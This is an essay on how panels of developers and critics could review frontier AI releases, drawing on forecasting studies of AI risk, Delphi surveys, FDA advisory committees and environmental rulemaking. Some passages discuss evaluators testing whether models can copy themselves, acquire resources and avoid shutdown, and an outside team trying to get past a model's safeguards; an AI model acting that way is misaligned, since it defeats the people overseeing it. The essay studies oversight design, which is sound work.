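In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and both reported that their views had become more extreme. A developer and a critic who read the same ambiguous test results could become entrenched in the same way.

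A like-minded panel can become more extreme as its members talk. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) asked people in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss political questions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, while differences within the groups shrank. A panel of mildly worried safety engineers might likewise become very worried without learning anything new, and a panel drawn from a developer's staff could become too relaxed.

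Newer studies suggest that neither outcome is inevitable. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polls, in which members of the public talk about an issue in organised groups and answer the same questions before and after the discussion. Participants' views shifted relative to one another rather than all moving together, and in a 2023 event disagreement grew on only 9 percent of the items. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion brought the most extreme members of a group closer together in every condition.

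Even constant disagreement can lead people to change their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those with a balanced chatbot and 33 percent of those whose chatbot always agreed. The difference between 59 and 33 percent was not statistically significant.

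Most of these people probably had little invested in their opinions, and they could concede a point to a chatbot without losing face. *Beyond Polarization* leaves open whether people with stronger commitments, such as AI experts and forecasters who have spent years defending a position, would respond in the same way.

### An eight-week adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds. Among scientists, this usually means designing a decisive test together (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 participants that tested rival hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether AI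 will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so people who disagree about it have to look for earlier signs.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an attempt to bring together people who disagreed about AI risk in April and May 2023. They ran the project for the Forecasting Research Institute and recruited 11 "sceptics" from a large forecasting tournament the institute had held the year before. The sceptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two were experts in a relevant field.

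The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The team expected each of them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The team started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project. It looked for people on both sides who would collaborate, so a real panel might well argue more.

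"Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the question and the concerned participants a median of 31. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for worry, and question sessions with experts from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government research agency.

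Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when it became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for events that might change their minds. The team and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the team turned the best into forecasting questions.

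The two sides remained far apart by both median and mean. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. But the mean fell in both groups, from 0.54 to 0.46 percent among the sceptics and from 28.4 to 23.8 percent among the concerned participants.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and leading figures in the field were calling for action. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

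The discussion may have prompted some of this. One of the three who pointed to policy had also been thinking harder about regulation. But the project had no comparison group, so we can't tell how far the same people would have moved in those two months by reading the news. The opponents did not drive each other to greater extremes, though the death penalty study might have suggested they would.

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

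A crux is a question whose answer would shift one or both sides' estimate of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks some event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average to the starting point:

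0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25.

Someone who expects the answer to a crux to lower their estimate of AI risk on average should lower it now. A crux is valuable when its possible answers lead to very different estimates and neither answer is almost certain in advance.

By the same arithmetic, a person who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1 percent. So even an open-minded sceptic will expect most evidence to change their estimate very little.

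The crux that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach a particular conclusion by the end of 2030. It would have to find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael:

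| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If METR found the abilities, both would become more worried, but Yael's worry would increase much more, so the gap would widen. The gap would narrow only if METR did not find them and Yael became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22 percent chance that METR finds the abilities, and calculate that the gap would shrink by 1.2 points on average. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A simple average of the two gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0 points.

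Even this small gain depends on whose forecast one uses. With Yael's forecast of 31.5 percent, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's estimate should, on average, end up where it began. With Blake's 15 percent, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. So Yael has no reason to expect the evidence to bring them closer, but Blake does, because Blake thinks that what worries Yael probably won't happen.

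Better cruxes may exist, and several surprises together might change people's views more than one would, though the team did not ask about combinations. The year 2030 is also early to look for evidence on a question about 2100, and people on the same side can interpret the same event differently. For example, some concerned participants said they would be less worried if METR found the abilities, because that would mean evaluators were catching the danger in time.

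Some answers would widen the disagreement. One question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. A "yes" would greatly reassure the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. For each side, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. A panel that asks an eminent safety researcher to settle a dispute may therefore persuade only the members who already trusted that researcher.

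Wide disagreement about what will happen does not always affect estimates of risk. The median concerned participant saw an 80 percent chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median sceptic saw 10 percent. Yet the median participant in each group would not change their risk estimate after learning the answer. A panel could spend a whole meeting on a question like this with little effect on its members' verdicts.

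The two sides also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070 (43 percent against 2 percent). This question mattered much more, and the concerned group would learn more from it than from any question that resolves by 2030. But such growth would make ten participants more worried and eight less worried, and would leave four unmoved. On average, learning the answer would push the two sides further apart.

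Some disputes have no crux of this kind. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. An event in 2030 could provide evidence about the factual and causal premises, but it could not settle a disagreement between two panel members about what level of risk is acceptable.

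### Cruxes for a release decision

A risk review can ask narrower questions and get answers in weeks. Suppose a developer and a critic disagree about the chance that a new model will give serious help to an attacker within a year. The panel has agreed to restrict the release if that chance is above 10 percent. An outside team is about to spend 500 hours trying to get past the safeguards, and the two members write down in advance what they would conclude:

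| | Developer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the test | 3% | 30% |
| Chance that the team gets through | 20% | 60% |
| Estimate if it gets through | 11% | 45% |
| Estimate if it does not | 1% | 7.5% |

Before the test, the developer would release the model and the critic would restrict it. Either result would bring them to the same decision. If the team gets through, both put the risk above 10 percent and agree to restrict, even though the gap between their estimates grows from 27 points to 34. If the team fails, both put the risk below 10 percent and agree to release.

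I chose these numbers to illustrate the point, and real members' estimates might not fall this way. But the example shows why the 1.2-point figure may make a panel's prospects look worse than they are. Members of a review need to end up on the same side of a threshold, which they can do while their estimates remain far apart.

One sceptic made a similar point about policy, writing that a 1 percent chance that AI would kill 60 percent of humanity should bring the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. Other sceptics also found their own low estimates worrying. A chair who knew only that members' estimates differed by a factor of 200 might wrongly assume that they could not agree on any safeguards.

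### What the two sides did learn

In a survey at the end of the 2023 project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. Sceptics could explain why making AI safe might be technically difficult and why competition might make companies careless. Some readers of the 2022 tournament had suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments for worry, which these results make less likely.

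A person can list an argument without fully understanding its force, and some participants still felt misunderstood. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Even so, another round of explanation may not remove a disagreement like this one.

Part of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated, which is one reason the METR question mattered to them. A panel might therefore spend less time on general arguments and more on designing a demonstration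 that both sides would accept.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically important mental tasks by 2100 (the median probability was 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned). But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

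At a participant's suggestion, the team asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe drop in human well-being. The median estimates were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

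The periods do not add up to the last row because each figure is a separate median. The two sides nearly agree about the next thousand years, partly because that question is broader. When the team asked only whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100, the medians were 32 percent and 1 percent. The long-term agreement is also of limited use to a panel deciding about a model that customers will use for a year or so. It could help with decisions such as whether to fund long-term safety research, where the exact century matters less.

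### Whose short-term forecasts held up

A 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Nobody can yet score the estimates for 2100, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked.

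The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that language models later reached. Experts had given 21.4 percent and superforecasters 9.3 percent for MATH, a set of competition problems. The corresponding probabilities were 25 and 7.2 percent for MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and 43.5 and 20.1 percent for QuALITY, a test of reading long texts.

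The experts also expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

If the three benchmark results were independent, they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by a factor of about 17 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2). But they all reflect the same general advance in language models, so together they may be little stronger evidence than one of them alone, a factor of two or three. They also measure what AI can do, whereas the two sides in 2023 disagreed mainly about the consequences. Fast progress undermines the sceptics' expectation that AI would take a long time to become capable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would want to harm people, or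 could kill everyone if it did.

The practical lesson for a panel is to record who predicted what. Trusting superforecasters over specialists would have been a mistake on the pace of AI, though a chair might reasonably have done so because superforecasters have strong general records and the specialists seemed too close to the subject. The equal scores across all 38 questions suggest that always preferring the specialists would not be safe either.

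### Who moves when the audience is new to the subject

People who know less about AI risk may change their views more easily. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard book event where Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the case with Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 more, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, but no second speaker defended the opposite view.

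Kestin and Soares matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after. The average estimate of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies went largely unhindered, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The change depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
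| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People's initial estimates did not predict who would change their minds, so familiarity with the subject seems to have mattered more than how worried they already were. Confidence also rose most among those who had known only a little, which is a concern for a panel because an hour with one persuasive speaker had left them considerably surer of themselves.

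The audience had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers studying the arguments was the speaker who made them. Ten experts are too few to support any conclusion about experts in general. Still, a commercial user or a newly appointed official could easily be in the same position as those newcomers, and may arrive at the discussion already persuaded if the developer briefs them first. An organiser could have both sides brief new members together, and ask for their estimates before and after to see whether either side's briefing accounted for most of any change.

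### Anonymous rounds instead of debate

Some organisers avoid direct confrontation by using the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Because they never meet, a famous or forceful member has less influence over the others.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with 272 experts from 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, but for most questions they answered only about risks they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

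On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12 percent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. With those precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent.

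These figures are far higher than the estimates from 2023, but they use a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". The term covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The 2022 tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, and its estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their experts were not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

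The final ratings alone don't show whether the experts persuaded each other or had agreed from the start. The researchers carried each person's earlier answers forward into the next round, which saved time but made it easy to leave a rating unchanged. The experts agreed most about extreme cases. They reached consensus, defined as at least 90 percent of ratings falling within one point of the median, on 81 percent of the items they considered extremely vulnerable to a risk and 14 percent of those they considered moderately vulnerable. On severity, they differed most about how likely the very worst outcomes were, which is also where people reviewing frontier AI most need help.

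Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not. The 2023 project gives little reason to expect this for estimates of catastrophe, but adversarial collaboration could still help identify what the disagreement is about, which anonymous ratings often leave unclear. A panel could use both methods, first collecting private estimates, then arranging discussions only on the questions where members were far apart.

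Of the 227 experts in the Delphi group who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and nine (4 percent) at frontier AI companies. The group decided that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other rule-makers, bore the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. That may be right, but the company employees had almost no weight in the decision, because nine dissenters among 227 would barely change a median. By contrast, a single developer would make up a quarter of a four-member panel.

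Anonymity lets company employees admit to a worry without annoying their employer, but it also prevents readers from discounting ratings that suit the rater's interests. In the formal models, a judge can use biased advice much better if they know which way each adviser leans. An organiser could keep the names secret and still publish the ratings by type of employer, as long as each group was large enough that nobody could guess who said what.

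### Opposed views without opposed jobs

The participants in these studies disagreed about AI risk, but the researchers did not choose them because they stood to gain from different verdicts. The institute paid its 2023 participants by the hour, whatever they concluded. A safety researcher may have built a career on the danger being real, and a superforecaster has a reputation for accuracy to protect, but neither would have lost a product launch by changing their estimate from 0.1 percent to 5 percent, or from 25 percent to 5 percent.

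The participants had little to lose, yet they barely changed their estimates in eight weeks. A developer's representative would probably concede even less in front of a regulator, though people's private views could differ from the positions they take on a panel. Searching for cruxes would also not help a developer and a critic who agree about the risk but want opposite verdicts.

Interests could also distort the choice of cruxes. In 2023, both sides wanted questions that would teach them something. A developer could instead propose a test that it already knew its model would pass, and a critic could propose one that no model could pass. If a panel used the METR question and agreed that a clean result would count in the model's favour, the developer would gain by giving the evaluators an older version or too little time. The panel would have to agree on what access the evaluators needed before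 accepting "nothing found" as an answer, and treat the question as still open if they didn't get that access.

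## Mixed panels in medicine, environmental regulation and other fields

The participants in the 2023 AI project had little at stake and parted after eight weeks. Members of real panels may serve for years, and the results affect companies, patients and campaigners. Three kinds of panel are documented well enough to study: committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs, negotiations in which opponents jointly draft a regulation, and stakeholder groups on environmental problems. On the drug committees, members with financial ties to one company somewhat favoured it. Opponents who negotiated rules learned from each other but still often ended up in court. Nobody assigned members to these panels at random, so some of the differences between panels may come from the problems they faced.

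### A hearing before mostly neutral judges

FDA drug committees resemble the arrangement that did best in the formal models and debate experiments, with interested parties arguing before people without a stake. The National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* describes a typical eight-hour meeting. The company seeking approval presents its evidence for about two hours. FDA scientists then give their view of it for an hour or two, and patients, doctors and others speak for an hour. The committee spends the remaining three hours or so on questions, discussion and a vote. It usually has about a dozen medical experts, at least one patient or consumer representative, and one person from industry.

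The FDA scientists are important because they don't work for the sponsor and can give the committee a second expert reading of the sponsor's evidence. A panel that reviews a frontier model with only the developer's report and a critic's outside tests has no independent reading of the developer's evidence.

The FDA makes the final decision after its advisory committees vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency followed its advisers in most cases from 2010 to 2021. When they disagreed, it was more often the FDA that favoured approval. When it approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually did so without calling the advisers back first. An AI developer that takes outside advice but keeps the release decision would have a stronger motive than the FDA to overrule a "no".

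### Ties to the sponsor and ties to its rivals

Members of the FDA's drug committees are supposed to be independent, but many of the people who know a disease best also consult for drug companies or own their shares. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined all 221 meetings of these committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. Only about 1 percent of members' appearances ended in recusal, meaning the member sat the meeting out.

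The researchers could compare votes at 76 meetings about particular products. Many of those votes were unanimous or involved no conflicts, which left few meetings for the comparison of individual members:

| Member's financial tie | Meetings compared | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to other members | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
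| A competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| Either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

Members paid by a rival company were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug, though they might be expected to vote against it. The result for the drug's own maker is too uncertain to mean much. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened more carefully for strong ties to the sponsor, or that a tie to any drug company may go with a favourable view of the industry.

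If the second explanation is right, an organiser should not count on a rival AI developer to be the opponent on a mixed panel. The rival might gain a few months of sales if the panel delayed the release of the model under review, but its own next model would face the same standard.

A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and its results were more intuitive. The table below gives them as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote from members with financial ties to the odds from members without. The last column converts these ratios to probabilities, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

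| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 83% |

The evidence for a difference between exclusive and shared ties is weaker than it looks, since a rough calculation from the published p-values shows that a gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily arise by chance. If the difference is real, ties to both sides may cancel out, so that someone paid by several companies behaves much like someone paid by none. That would be good for AI panels, because many outside researchers have worked with more than one developer. Another possible explanation is that people with many ties are the most eminent specialists, who are freer to displease any one company.

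The figures also don't prove that money changes votes. A company will naturally invite doctors who already like its drug onto its advisory board, which could account for much of the 83 percent. Either way, an AI panel would have reason to worry about such a member, because a supporter of the developer would hold a seat meant for a neutral expert.

A single member's lean matters less on a larger panel. If the other ten members of an 11-member committee are each equally likely to vote either way, the last member's vote decides the outcome only when they split five to five, which happens about a quarter of the time. An exclusive tie that raises that member's chance of a favourable vote from 50 to 60 percent therefore raises the chance of a favourable majority by about 2.5 percentage points. On a three-member panel, the same tie adds 5 points, and a seat on the sponsor's advisory board adds about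 17 points.

This helps explain why Lurie and colleagues found that removing every member with a conflict of interest wouldn't have changed the majority at any meeting, though it would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. But a 2005 committee on painkillers, which their study didn't cover, would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market if it had excluded members who had consulted for the makers. Those members cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent among members without conflicts.

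Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that committee members' conflicts affect their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who speak at the hearings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies often pay for speakers' travel and can choose to bring patients whom the drug has helped.

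### Seats for industry, patients and consumers

The FDA lets industry representatives join advisory committee discussions but not vote. A 1997 law required an industry representative on newly created drug committees, and according to Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committees*, the agency then decided to add non-voting representatives to existing committees.

Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the industry member can vote only on procedural matters, such as the minutes, and represents the whole industry instead of one company. If the discussion affects the member's own employer, the member must tell the committee but can stay and take part in general terms, without arguing the employer's position. The regulation also forbids "unseemly advocacy". A related rule, in LegalFix's *Section 14.84*, exempts these members from the usual ban on financial conflicts, on the grounds that they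 represent an interest and have no vote.

The FDA gives the example of an industry member who warns that a proposed study would cost a great deal, add little information and delay the product. In an interview for BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter said that industry members can also point out problems with manufacturing or supply. The sponsor generally can't raise these problems unless a committee member asks. An AI panel could include an industry member to learn whether a safeguard it wants is practical to build. Confidentiality would be a difficulty, as it is at the FDA, where industry members can see confidential commercial data only if they have been appointed as special government employees. An AI developer would be reluctant to show its test records to a competitor's engineer.

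In April 2025 FDA commissioner Martin Makary announced that employees of regulated companies would no longer serve as official members of the agency's advisory committees unless the law required an industry representative. The FDA said they could still attend and present their views, and could serve in rare cases when nobody else had the expertise. Kanter expected little change, because the industry members had no vote and the 1997 law protected many of their seats. *Clarification* (Serebrov, 2025) likewise reported that the policy might have little effect on drug and device committees. In March 2026 *FDA Advisory Committees*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026), still described non-voting industry seats on the committees that review opioids. Makary resigned in May 2026 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

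Rules about employers also miss people who favour a product for other reasons. In July 2026 an FDA panel considered easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs with a popular following. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported beforehand that some of the panel's experts promoted them. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite a lack of good evidence that they were safe or worked. The votes were close enough that a few enthusiasts could have decided the outcome, though the votes alone don't show that they did.

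The patient and consumer seats should bring in people whose interests differ from the companies'. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines who filled these seats at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11 percent of them, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Often nobody disclosed the connection at the meeting.

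Sutter (2024), in *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*, reported complaints that many consumer seats were vacant or had gone to people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups rather than consumer advocates. An AI panel could have the same problem with its critic's seat, since research groups and civil society organisations may receive grants or free model access from developers. Disclosure forms tend to ask only about members' personal finances, so they would not reveal this support.

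### Opponents who draft a rule together

In an ordinary US rulemaking, an agency writes a draft and then invites comments. In a negotiated rulemaking, the agency, companies, campaigners and other affected parties write the draft together. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes how they make trade-offs until all of them can accept the draft. For instance, a refinery might agree to a lower pollution limit in return for two more years to meet it. Congress endorsed the method in a 1990 law, which it made permanent in 1996. Supporters hoped that negotiation would produce rules sooner and that parties who had agreed to a rule would not sue over it.

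Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, concluded that negotiated rulemaking neither reduced litigation nor saved appreciable time. Opponents went to court over six of the 12 negotiated rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adopted, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. Coglianese also argued that negotiation can create new conflicts, such as disputes over who got a seat or whether the final rule matches what the parties agreed.

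However, if these 12 rules are treated as a sample, it is a small one, and six out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that negotiation nearly eliminates lawsuits, but it does little to show that negotiation causes them.

Langbein and Kerwin (2000) instead compared how participants in negotiated and conventional EPA rulemakings judged the process. According to Freeman and Langbein's summary of the results in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, negotiation did better at producing information, helping the parties learn and building trust, and participants found the resulting rules more acceptable. Freeman and Langbein object that earlier studies had looked at little besides time and lawsuits, and so had missed most of negotiation's benefits.

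Both sides may be right, because a company can learn a lot in a negotiation, think well of the people across the table, and still sue over a clause that will cost it $50 million. Someone who had no seat in the negotiation can also sue. Suing is expensive, so a lawsuit is a fairly reliable sign of serious discontent, but counting cases treats a small technical challenge like an attack on the whole rule. Participants' ratings can capture more, but they come from people who helped write the rule and may not want to think they wasted their time.

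The EPA's choice of which rules to negotiate complicates both comparisons. Guidance on negotiated rulemaking recommends it for rules with few parties, a limited number of issues and a firm deadline, and advises against it where the science is unsettled. If the EPA followed that advice, its negotiated rules should have been easier than average, which would make the six lawsuits look worse for negotiation and the good ratings less impressive. If the agency instead negotiated when it expected trouble, the lawsuits would look less bad and the ratings more impressive.

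Neither result shows whether the negotiated rules protected people better, and some evidence suggests that they favoured the better-off parties. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found that negotiated rules appeared more responsive to participants than conventional ones, but that their results may also have been more unequal. Negotiation takes staff time and technical knowledge, which a frontier AI developer can supply far more easily than a small campaign group.

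Negotiations can also fail. *The Role of Courts in Regulatory Negotiation* describes talks among four industries and four unions over workplace exposure to benzene, which causes cancer. The rulemaking had already lasted nearly ten years and been to the Supreme Court. The parties made real progress but never reached a final agreement, largely for reasons outside the talks. They still thought the effort was worthwhile because each had come to understand what the others needed.

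The participants in the 2023 AI project similarly came to understand their opponents better without reaching agreement. That outcome can be useful to a regulator with years to write a rule, but a panel that has a month to comment on a model needs a way to finish even if its members disagree.

### The record of 239 environmental cases

Negotiated rules are a small and specialised group. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2002) examined 239 published case studies covering a much wider range of environmental decisions, from local planning to national management of natural resources. It looked at whether bargaining among interest groups had pushed science aside, as critics of stakeholder panels had feared.

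The researchers used a case survey, coding more than 100 attributes of each case study so that they could compare the cases. To assess quality, they looked for evidence that the stakeholders had improved on the existing situation, contributed new information, ideas or analysis, and had adequate access to scientific and technical help.

Most of the cases contained such evidence, and Beierle concluded there was little reason to fear poor decisions. Processes that put more weight on reaching consensus scored higher on quality.

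That last finding seems to contradict the experiments in which groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did better than groups using the consensus approach. The reason may be that requiring consensus makes opponents examine each other's arguments but lets like-minded people agree without doing so. People in the laboratory had no stake and mostly similar information, so they could talk until they agreed without examining much. A farmer, a water company and a conservation group start far apart, and if each can refuse to sign, the others have to answer its objections.

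There are also less favorable explanations. Agencies may seek consensus mainly on problems where they expect to reach it. A writer who watched a group reach agreement may also describe its decision more kindly, and the coders worked only from the written account.

The bigger problem is that the published cases may overrepresent successes. Suppose stakeholder panels improve decisions half the time, and researchers write up 60 percent of the successes but only 20 percent of the failures. Successes will then make up three-quarters of the published cases. Beierle could not correct for this, because no list of unpublished failures exists. A panel that disbanded after two meetings would be especially unlikely to get a case study.

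The cases also have no comparison group, so we can't tell whether five neutral specialists would have improved on the status quo more than the stakeholders did. Beierle and Cayford, who used the same 239 cases, judged public participation against five goals, including better decisions, less conflict and more trust in institutions. Neutral specialists would probably be a poor substitute for the public on several of these goals, since they can't say on behalf of a town which risks it is willing to live with. The evidence for including affected people is therefore stronger when a panel decides how much risk is acceptable than when it estimates how large the risk is.

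Another advantage of local environmental panels over a frontier AI panel is that a fisherman or nearby resident often knows things about a river that the agency doesn't. Few people outside the developer know much about a model before its release.

### Critics convened without their opponents

The legal requirement that federal advisory committees be "fairly balanced" has been hard to enforce. In *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992), a judge on the US District Court for the District of Columbia described the existing decisions as a "legal quagmire" without coherent guidelines. In one of those decisions, a US senator and a private citizen had sued over the membership of the National Petroleum Council, which consisted entirely of oil industry representatives. A judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing, the legal right to sue.

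The Energy Department's Climate Working Group is a recent example of a panel without balance. The department set it up in March 2025 to write a report challenging the scientific consensus, and its five members were known for their scepticism about mainstream climate science. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the group worked in secret and sent its report to the EPA in May. The EPA was preparing to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, on which many US climate rules rest. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged in its complaint that no member of the group agreed with the great majority of climate scientists.

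The opposing side responded after publication instead. Dozens of independent scientists wrote a joint rebuttal saying the report was full of errors and misrepresented the research, according to NPR (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright disbanded the group in early September, about a month after two environmental organisations sued.

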